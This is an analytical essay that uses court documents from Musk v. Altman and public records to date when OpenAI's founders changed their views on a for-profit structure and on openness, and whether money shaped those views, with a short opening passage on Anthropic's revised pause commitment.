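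Showing that a doubt came early can also be embarrassing. Karnofsky writes that when he promoted these policies, he already thought that protecting models from governments was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He had assumed that companies would push back on impossible requirements, and that they would "figure something out" if regulation did not arrive. If he remembers correctly, money had nothing to do with that doubt, but the public heard a firm promise while one of the idea's main advocates expected that companies might have to revise it. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known that people would treat revisions as dishonourable.

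Thezvi thinks the company benefited from that impression and should lose trust as a result, but credits it for admitting the change in advance. Habryka agrees that a company can be right to abandon a promise and still be answerable for breaking it. He calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. GovAI's researchers are less troubled, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. The sequence test can't settle this dispute, because a lab can change its view honestly and still owe something to people who relied on the old one.

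Karnofsky has a private document about when he would think a unilateral pause right, and he says he may adapt it for publication. It would be far stronger evidence if he published it now than if he published it after Anthropic had decided whether to pause.

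## OpenAI's move to a capped-profit company, 2017–2019

Unlike Karnofsky, who can decide how much of his private thinking to publish, OpenAI's founders had to hand over emails, text messages and one founder's diary in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit Elon Musk filed in August 2024. Outsiders can therefore date their change of view more closely than almost any other at an AI lab.

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist. The fullest summary of the evidence is Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She was deciding whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, which was Musk's. Her summary therefore leans towards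 his version, though neither side disputes the documents. Many of the emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* on the forum LessWrong, and OpenAI (2024) published some of them in its own defence.

### The structure and the reason for it

OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, could sell investors a share of its profits, which a nonprofit cannot do. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk on March 6, 2019, the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the company, according to the court order.

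The draft's stated reason was that the work would cost many billions of dollars, which a nonprofit could not raise. The sequence test treats that reason as the new belief, and the table shows the history of the belief beside the history of the money. Some of the information on Microsoft's side comes from GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. GeekWire warns that Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his claims.

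| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Microsoft offers the nonprofit $60 million of computing for $10 million | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| June 2017 | Musk asks Microsoft for 10,000 more servers | GeekWire |
| July 12, 2017 | Sutskever puts the cost of hardware at up to $10 billion | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| July 13, 2017 | Brockman agrees with Musk that a nonprofit "may not be the right one now" | OpenAI |
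| August 2017 | Microsoft executives balk at the cost of the servers | GeekWire |
| September 20, 2017 | Talks with Musk about a for-profit fail | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| November 6, 2017 | Brockman writes in his diary that "we truly want the b-corp" | Court order |
| January 31, 2018 | Brockman tells Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| February 20, 2018 | Musk resigns from the board | Court order |
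| March 2018 | Altman shows Microsoft a plan for a commercial venture | Court order |
| April 2, 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| August 31, 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP | Court order |
| March 11, 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP | Court order |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion | Court order |

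### The summer of 2017

The founders' belief about cost is unusually well documented, because Sutskever wrote down both his old view and his new one. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce those ideas, and that large computing clusters "play a less important role". On June 12, 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

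He also explained that Google's extra machines had given it little advantage over universities, because they only let it run more experiments at once. Researchers had recently learned to join hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, in a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could manage, so the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times bigger. A month later he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he thought would cost up to $18 million over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially. He guessed that OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware.

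This looks like a change of view based on evidence. Sutskever cited evidence that other people could check, including a Facebook paper on training with 256 GPUs, and OpenAI's own program for playing the video game Dota 2 was already running into the limits he described. The emails also slightly correct the company's later account. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had realised in "early 2017" that it would need billions, but the emails it published in support date from June and July.

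On the night of July 13, 33 hours after Sutskever's $10 billion email, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the lab, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right form early on but perhaps no longer, and Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which he didn't list. The conversation had started with a possible merger between OpenAI and Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, so a particular deal was already under consideration. Within a week, Sutskever's list of upcoming work included designing the for-profit structure and negotiating the merger.

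The idea dates back to at least November 2015. Before OpenAI had announced its existence, Musk wrote in an email that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The founders chose a nonprofit anyway, and the view did not prevail until the summer of 2017.

### Microsoft's money

Microsoft began giving OpenAI discounted computing in 2016, before the founders changed their view. But the discount gave OpenAI no reason to become a company, because Microsoft offered it for nonprofit research. An internal presentation from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit whose work could improve Microsoft's reputation in AI. If the discount influenced the founders at all, it encouraged them to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

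The request of summer 2017 is harder to interpret because it overlaps with the new belief. In June, Musk telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and thought afterward that there was a good chance Microsoft would supply the servers. Altman sent a formal pitch in August. OpenAI wanted cheap computing in exchange for publicity, and GeekWire mentions no offer of shares. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

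Microsoft had therefore turned OpenAI down by the time Brockman wrote in November that he truly wanted a for-profit. In January 2018, one Microsoft executive told Altman that he couldn't find colleagues to sponsor a larger deal, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". It is unlikely that the founders changed their opinions in 2017 to please an investor that was refusing to sell them cheap servers. Their preference for a for-profit passes the sequence test because it came two years before Microsoft's $1 billion investment.

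The result is much weaker for the structure they built. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and services. Scott wondered whether the big donors knew, and wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". On March 25, Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering letting four or five interested large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment, which is the first mention of a cap in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. She did not name the companies, but Altman had corporate investors in mind when he was designing the cap.

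There is little written record of the following months, partly because Altman chose not to put some things in writing. In December 2018 he told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He also offered to discuss fundraising but said he would "prefer not to put" that in an email. On March 6, 2019 he wrote that OpenAI had tested the new structure with possible investors, who seemed to like it, and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment with an investor he didn't name.

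OpenAI was already in talks about money when it announced its capped-profit structure. It announced the money four months later, so someone who saw only the two announcements would have thought the structure came first. The same thing happens in the version of the Pellworth story where the lab announces its shorter tests before its contract.

### The need for capital

An independent lab always has an incentive to raise money, but OpenAI's need for it grew abruptly in June and July 2017, at the same time as the founders' view changed. Sutskever's discovery about big experiments made the lab's work far more expensive and gave the founders a reason to doubt that donations would cover the cost. Because the discovery caused both the incentive and the new view, the order of events cannot separate them. The need for capital is also the reason OpenAI gives, so even a complete archive would show the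 reason and the incentive arriving together.

An observer can still ask whether the reason was a good one. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) reports that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 1.3% of the $10 billion in Sutskever's estimate. The comparison isn't decisive, because once a lab starts taking investments, it has less reason to ask for donations and donors have less reason to give.

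The founders disagreed about how much a nonprofit could raise. In September 2017, according to Zilis, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also said that someone called Holden, evidently Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board by 2019, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million, though Karnofsky had not committed himself. All of these sums were far below $10 billion. The account of Karnofsky's view is third-hand, but it matters because he disliked the change and stood to gain nothing from shares in OpenAI.

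OpenAI was not running out of cash. In November 2017 Brockman put its needs for 2018 at $150 million at most, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that it had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. It could have carried on as a smaller nonprofit, and needed billions only if it meant to build AGI itself, ahead of much richer companies.

### Rivalry with Google

The founders had that ambition before they started the lab. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On the day OpenAI launched, he warned that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits. The founders ran a nonprofit for a year and a half while wanting to beat Google, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why they changed their minds in 2017.

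The cost of competing changed. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, roughly 170 times as many as OpenAI. His old view made this gap a modest handicap, but his new view implied that OpenAI would lose.

But the rivalry was a reason to grow, and OpenAI could do that in more than one way. Musk proposed merging it into Tesla, his car company. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, argued for the merger in January 2018. He agreed that donations could never match Google's spending and thought a for-profit would attract a lot of investment, but he worried that investors might "exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". His view that donations were not enough is useful evidence, although he worked for the company he was recommending. By OpenAI's account, Tesla could have supplied a billion-dollar budget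 right away, but the founders refused, so the rivalry alone doesn't explain why they wanted a company of their own.

The same rivalry later brought in Microsoft. In June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own systems. Google's progress thus explains much of why OpenAI wanted capital and why Microsoft was willing to supply it.

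### Personal gain

The founders had at first tried to keep personal wealth separate from their decisions. In June 2015, Altman proposed giving researchers shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the fund he then ran. Their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he said should remove some of the conflict. A for-profit OpenAI would end that separation, because its staff would own part of what they were building.

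By August 28, 2017, six weeks after Brockman's text about the nonprofit, he and Sutskever were discussing their stakes with Zilis. Brockman leaned towards an equal split, but Zilis thought he and Sutskever would settle for stakes somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the company and initial control, and on September 15 his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

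The talks collapsed on September 20, when Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email on behalf of himself and Brockman. Most of it is about power. They feared that Musk would end up with absolute control over AGI, and they questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not objected to Musk's control earlier, since they had thought their equity was good enough and had seen no need to worry.

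Few people make such an admission, and it deserves a lot of weight because they wrote it at the time, to the people they were negotiating with, and it did them no credit. It also shows an incentive influencing them before anyone had been paid, as the bargaining experiments would predict. But they admitted only that their expected shares had made them careless about who would control the for-profit, not that they wanted a for-profit for the money. In the same email they offered to give up their equity and personal control if working with Musk required it.

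Gonzalez Rogers quotes Brockman's diary from that month, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". OpenAI says it rejected those terms because giving one man control would be contrary to its mission, and the email of September 20 supports that. But the diary suggests that at least one founder also had a financial reason, which OpenAI's public explanation leaves out.

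The for-profit preference therefore fails the sequence test, because its timing doesn't rule out personal gain as a motive. Brockman's text came before any surviving message about his shares, but anyone who proposes turning a nonprofit into a company can foresee that its founders will own some of it. Passing the test would require an earlier document in which he supported a for-profit that gave him no stake, and none has emerged.

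Altman is a partial comparison, since he told Musk in October 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. He said this after the fact and had an interest in the matter, but if it is accurate, the man who designed the capped-profit company expected no direct return from it. He did become its chief executive, a role Sutskever and Brockman had noticed he cared about.

### The incentive to praise the nonprofit

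The sequence test also applies to what the founders told Musk after the talks failed. Musk, who had been giving $5 million a quarter, wrote on the afternoon of September 20 that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". The next morning Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and a day later Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it.

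Here a financially convenient opinion followed the incentive within hours. Two months earlier Brockman had told Musk that the path "must be" a for-profit from 2018. Altman's position is less clear. He had been warier than the others about giving Musk control, and Zilis reported that he was happy the for-profit was off because the team could get back to work. His enthusiasm may have been real, but he expressed it at a very convenient time.

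Brockman's pledge of January 31, 2018 has the same weakness. He told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to retain it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit. He promised only to try, and a careful reader could have seen that an alternative was already in preparation. Earlier in that email, he reported that the people he had been talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", and he mentioned that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. The founders had just given up on an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public that they had hoped would raise $10 billion.

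### One diary page, two quotations

Both sides rely most on Brockman's notes of November 6, 2017. He and Sutskever were deciding what to tell Musk, who wanted them to commit to the nonprofit on terms that included more board seats for himself. Musk's lawyers quoted extracts from the notes in a court filing, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replied with longer passages that included them. The "b-corp" in the notes is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

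| Words that Musk's filing quotes | Musk's reading | What OpenAI adds |
|---|---|---|
| "we truly want the b-corp" | The founders had a secret plan | Sutskever says he "can be made happy in the non-profit world"; a well-funded nonprofit is second on a list of options |
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | Brockman worried about hiding the plan | The next lines set out what they should say instead: they have concerns and want to see what they can raise |
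| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman knew the plan was wrong | The line follows a meeting that Brockman thought had gone as well as it could |

OpenAI has the stronger reading of the second passage. Brockman wrote that if they professed commitment and became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He was giving himself a reason not to make the promise. Read with the next lines, the note seems more like an attempt to avoid a lie than a plan to tell one.

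The first passage favours Musk a little. OpenAI's additions show that the preference was not absolute, but the B-corp was still first on the list of options, and quitting to start again was third. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff knew of the preference. Yet Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty for hiding that they still hoped to set up a for-profit without him. OpenAI explains that he was imagining what would happen if they accepted Musk's terms, which they never did. That is possible, but the word "correctly" doesn't fit the explanation well.

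Each side also made a cut that helped its case. According to Musk's filing, he insisted on a September 2017 call that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the full notes of the call, he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that "is B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). The cut reverses the meaning of the passage, and Gonzalez Rogers's summary repeats the shortened version. OpenAI's post omits Brockman's question about $1 billion and an entry from a few days after November 6, headed "our plan", in which he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

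Both sides accept that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit by November 2017. They disagree about Brockman's motives and how much he told Musk, which matters less for dating the change. Brockman's diary was private, so he had no audience to please. Altman, who went on to build the capped-profit structure, describes his own views on the same page as weakly held, so the diary is poor evidence of what he thought.

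### Was it the same belief?

The 2017 preference can support the 2019 structure only if the two have the same content. Both would let investors buy a share of OpenAI's future, which is an important similarity, but they otherwise differ a good deal.

| | Founders' preference, autumn 2017 | Arrangement of July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Capped-profit partnership |
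| Limit on investors' returns | None in the published emails | 100 times for the first investors, $20 billion for Microsoft |
| Role of the nonprofit | Unsettled; Musk would keep it "in some form" | Its board controls the company |
| Outside power | No one person to have absolute control | Microsoft can block major decisions |
| Computing | Reluctance to depend on Tesla | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud supplier |
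| Products | No exclusive licence discussed | Microsoft alone may sell one model for a year |

Some of these changes made the structure more faithful to the mission than the founders' first choice. In September 2017 Sutskever had considered keeping the nonprofit beside an ordinary company, but found the idea less appealing because the company would not be "beholden" to anyone. The 2019 structure addressed this concern by putting the nonprofit's board in charge. It would also be strange for people who cared only about getting rich to invent a profit cap that applied to employees as well as investors.

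The cap may have restrained investors little. Microsoft could receive up to 20 times its investment. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told Nadella that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". According to the court order, the nonprofit would receive its residual share only after profits "north of $250 billion". If so high a cap would rarely apply, the 2019 company was closer to the B-corp of 2017 than the announcement implied. The draft announcement also said that the founders had considered becoming a for-profit but feared giving up the mission. Sixteen months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had put a form of for-profit at the top of their list.

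The exclusive terms have the least support in OpenAI's earlier discussions. In 2016 Musk objected when Microsoft wanted OpenAI to promote its products in return for a discount, and Altman promised to make sure there were "no strings attached". In November 2017 Sutskever did not want OpenAI to be locked into Tesla, and Altman said a deal would depend on how strategically dependent it made OpenAI. Less than two years later, OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would be its only supplier of cloud computing. It also gave Microsoft an exclusive right to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release the model openly. An internal memo of June 2019 described Microsoft's approval rights over changes to the company's structure, mergers and payouts. Microsoft had made 85% of the partners' contributions, which gave it an effective veto.

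The founders' early records therefore do not support the exclusive terms and, if anything, count against them. OpenAI's view probably had not changed: it still disliked depending on one company but accepted this in exchange for $1 billion. In that case, the money explains the exclusive terms, and a 2017 diary entry in favour of a for-profit cannot justify them. Sutskever's 2016 email expecting the lab to become less open is a separate matter, since he gave safety as the reason and did not mention licences.

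### Three readings of the record

According to OpenAI, everyone learned in 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars and agreed, Musk included, that the lab needed a for-profit arm, but they fell out over who would control it. The founders then tried to raise money as a nonprofit, couldn't raise enough, and built a structure that kept the nonprofit in charge. The change in Sutskever's emails supports this account, as do Musk's attempt to create a company and the other founders' refusal to give him control of it.

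Musk starts from the same early date but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that Brockman and Altman reassured him while secretly planning a company that would enrich them, and that OpenAI then changed in small steps, so that he didn't see the whole change until 2023. After leaving the board, he paid a little under $10 million of OpenAI's rent, continuing until September 2020. The diary's questions about money support his account, as do the founders' own admission and how quickly they professed loyalty to the nonprofit after he threatened to stop paying.

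The order of events doesn't show which of these two readings is right, because both sides date the preference for a for-profit to 2017, well before Microsoft's investment. OpenAI cites the early date as evidence that Microsoft did not buy its opinion, and Musk cites it as evidence that the founders were already deceiving him. A third reading is that the documents will never settle the question, because the need for capital, the hope of personal wealth and the new belief all appeared within about ten weeks. Gonzalez Rogers sent the fraud claim to trial partly because the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive, which implies that they could also be read otherwise.

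The third reading is right about motive but concedes too much. The documents all but rule out Microsoft's $1 billion investment as the original reason for wanting a for-profit. They support a sincere change of mind about the cost of AI, since Sutskever argued for the new estimate in detail before anyone discussed shares in writing. They also show that expected wealth influenced at least two founders while they were choosing a structure. Most likely, the new estimate gave the founders a good reason to want a company, and the prospect of owning part of it made them less inclined to look hard for an alternative.

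### What the jury decided

The verdict, which the jury reached in less than two hours, has not resolved any of this. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that on May 18, 2026, a jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advice and dismissed his claims.

A claim like Musk's expires a fixed number of years after the plaintiff discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury had to decide whether he should have known enough before those dates. He had received the draft terms in August 2018 and the draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured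 by Microsoft". Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him about the 2019 deal, the 2020 licence or the 2023 investment, according to GeekWire.

None of those dates shows when the founders changed their minds. The jury could have reached the same verdict on the same evidence whether they decided on a for-profit in 2015 or only in the week before they announced it. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk complained afterwards that the only question was "WHEN they did it", in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), but the jury had to decide when he could have found out.

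The diary helped Musk most if the founders had been planning a for-profit since 2017, but he also had to show that he couldn't reasonably have discovered the plan until years later. This was difficult because he had already testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". OpenAI's task was easier, since the more openly it had discussed a for-profit with Musk, the weaker both his accusation of secrecy and his excuse for waiting became.

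Musk says he will appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but this may be difficult. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports the judge's view that the timing was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are also still before the same judge, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. On May 19 he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first part so that he could appeal at once. When Mondaq reviewed the case some time after August 10, 2026, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. A separate Ninth Circuit appeal by his company xAI concerns alleged theft of trade secrets. In July the judge also appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole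 dispute, which could end the case without any court ruling on the founders' promises.

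## OpenAI's retreat from openness

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders publicly promised openness. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, the lab's research director, wrote in a private email, made public during Musk's lawsuit, that OpenAI would become less open. He wrote this before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, so Microsoft's money can't have been the source of that belief. The email is also evidence that the founders were not telling the public everything they expected.

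The sequence test helps show whether money led someone to a belief, but not whether they were candid about it. Suppose Pellworth's head of testing had added to her November memo that the company should keep advertising six months of tests for now because it helped with hiring. The memo would still be evidence that she did not get her view from the phone maker, but anyone who joined Pellworth because of its careful testing would have a fair complaint.

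### The public promise and the private email

In the post announcing OpenAI on December 11, 2015, Brockman and Sutskever said that the lab would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). When Levy asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor.

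Altman could have given another answer. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he had told Musk on November 20 that the lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts would mention the rule. Altman was therefore planning for secrecy three weeks before the launch, whether or not the final bylaws included the rule. He did not mention this plan in the passages the essay quotes.

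The essay argued that openness helps careless teams. If a cautious team publishes its methods and then spends years on safety tests, a reckless team will download the methods, skip the tests and win. The author hoped that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies Hassabis as the sender, though his name is redacted in other copies of the exchange. DeepMind was OpenAI's main rival, so Hassabis had his own reasons to dislike a competitor that gave its work away.

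Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He summarised the essay's worry about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, and wrote that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

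This is good evidence of what Sutskever believed, because he was writing to three colleagues and had no investor to please. It is weaker evidence about Musk, because "Yup" does not show which of Sutskever's points he meant. But Musk agreed again that March. A fact-checker at *Wired* had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman sent Musk a draft answer. Brockman proposed to say that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk wrote back, "Sounds good".

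Brockman's draft also counts in the founders' favour. A little over three months after the launch, he was willing to tell a magazine that OpenAI might hold things back. OpenAI's 2018 Charter also predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing. After that, nobody could fairly accuse the lab of hiding that it might become more secretive for safety reasons, but neither document mentions recruitment.

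### Why openness was convenient

Hiring was the founders' most pressing problem in 2015. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote to Altman three days before the launch. Brockman had wanted messaging that would appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire.

OpenAI could not match what the researchers it wanted earned elsewhere. In February 2016 it was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Brockman was trying to hire one researcher who received about $765,000 a year from Google, mostly in stock, and another who received $800,000 from Facebook. To help make up the difference, OpenAI offered its mission, including the freedom to publish. In drafts of its launch announcement, it admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and the structure mattered more to the best people. It left the pay out of the published version.

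We therefore can't tell from the timing whether the founders believed in openness before they had an incentive to. In his first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, Altman suggested in a single sentence that the technology should belong to the world and that the project could attract many of the top 50 researchers, which was itself an incentive to be open. He may have been entirely sincere, but a critic cannot treat the openness of 2015 as a pure conviction that money later corrupted.

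### What OpenAI did, and the reasons it gave

| Date | Conduct | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Withholds the full GPT-2 language model and releases a much smaller one | Fear of misuse, such as fake news and spam |
| November 2019 | Releases the full GPT-2 | No strong evidence of misuse so far |
| June 2020 | Offers GPT-3 through a commercial interface instead of releasing it | Revenue, the cost of running large models, control over misuse |
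| September 2020 | Licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft | Part of the partnership announced in 2019 |
| March 2023 | Describes GPT-4 without its size, training data or methods | Competition and safety |
| August 2025 | Releases two open-weight models | Altman had said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history |

The decision to hold back GPT-2 fits the early record best. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) quoted the lab's Charter from the year before and presented the decision as a possible first case of the concerns it had predicted. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a widespread view among language researchers that OpenAI had no reason to hold the model back except to attract media attention. Publicity is an incentive too, and OpenAI ended its post by saying it was hiring. But it also admitted that it was not sure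 the decision was right.

It then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the full model in November. OpenAI reported that people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. The full release came four months after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, which suggests that the money had not turned OpenAI against openness in general. But OpenAI gave up little by releasing the model, because other groups had published larger ones since August.

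OpenAI's reasons changed with GPT-3. It let customers send text to the model and receive replies, but kept the weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter a model independently. When OpenAI (2020) explained why it had not open-sourced the models, it listed revenue first. It also argued that few organisations could afford to run such large models, and that it could cut off an abusive customer but could not recall a published model. The concern about misuse is documented from Brockman's 2016 draft through the Charter to GPT-2. The founders' concern about revenue dates from 2017, when they realised how much money they would need.

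Three months later OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which called the licence exclusive in its headline (Microsoft, 2020). OpenAI's notice the same day did not use the word and assured customers that their access would continue (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI could have argued that one licensee is easier to supervise than many, but it gave no safety reason in the notice. Sutskever's email does not explain the licence either, because he had written that everyone should benefit from AI, which is hard to reconcile with exclusivity.

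By GPT-4, OpenAI was withholding technical details as well as the weights. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it declined to describe the model's size, hardware, data or training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, reports Sutskever saying that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name*, reports that he told The Verge much the same.

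In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether safety or the need for cash from Microsoft and others had driven the decision. He replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver, and that OpenAI was "in the competitive phase". He neither confirmed nor denied the part about Microsoft, but OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft's Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth* quotes a February 2021 email in which Altman, while negotiating for more money from Microsoft, told the company he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

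### A change of mind or a forecast

In the Verge interview, Sutskever also described a change of view, saying of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to be unbelievably potent. He had written something very close to this to Musk seven years before, which leaves OpenAI with a dilemma.

If the belief dates from 2016, Microsoft's money did not cause it, because the belief came more than three years before the investment and more than four before the licence. But in that case, Sutskever had no change of mind to report in 2023. Within a month of the launch, he already expected OpenAI to become less open, even as it was using its openness to attract staff.

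If the 2016 email was only a forecast, Sutskever could have sincerely supported openness when he wrote it and changed his mind later, so the email does not show when OpenAI decided to close its models. He had predicted that OpenAI would become less open as AI approached, because sharing would become dangerous. In 2023 he said that danger was not yet the main reason. By his account, OpenAI had closed its models early, for competitive reasons that he had not mentioned in 2016.

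The belief that needs dating is therefore that OpenAI should keep its methods from rivals. Brockman's draft and the Charter don't help date it either, since both justify secrecy on grounds of danger alone. To pass the sequence test, OpenAI would need a record of the competitive argument from before 2017, when its need for capital suddenly grew. A record from before July 2019 would at least show that Microsoft's investment had not produced the argument.

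Sutskever's "we were wrong" has innocent explanations. He may have been speaking for OpenAI, whose public position had been more open than his private one. He may also have forgotten the email he wrote seven years earlier and exaggerated his past naivety, as the students on the study skills course did.

### OpenAI's defence and the critics' answer

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange on March 5, 2024, in reply to an earlier lawsuit by Musk, and argued that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". On this account the lab has been consistent, because it always meant to share the benefits of AI rather than the science, and it became less open as its models improved, as Sutskever had said it would.

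This is a strong defence against Musk. In February 2023 he tweeted that he had named the lab "Open" AI because it was open source, but in 2016 he had answered "Yup" to an email that explained the name differently. He had also approved Brockman's draft.

The email is a weaker defence against everyone else. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, present it alongside Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. A critic can accept that the email is genuine and still make that complaint, because Sutskever had justified secrecy by the danger of sharing, while OpenAI went on to practise it mainly for business reasons. A private email also doesn't show that OpenAI was consistent with what it had told the public. Researchers who accepted lower pay in 2016 had Altman's promise that everything would be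 available to everyone, but only four people had seen Sutskever's reply.

OpenAI's quotation of the email in the main text of its post ends just before the words about recruitment. Without those words, Sutskever appears only to be setting out a principle, when he was also explaining why openness was useful for the time being. Three weeks later, in a submission to a US government consultation on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) wrote that many companies release weights for reasons that include "brand, recruiting". The submission did not mention that one of OpenAI's founders had given recruiting as a reason for sharing everything.

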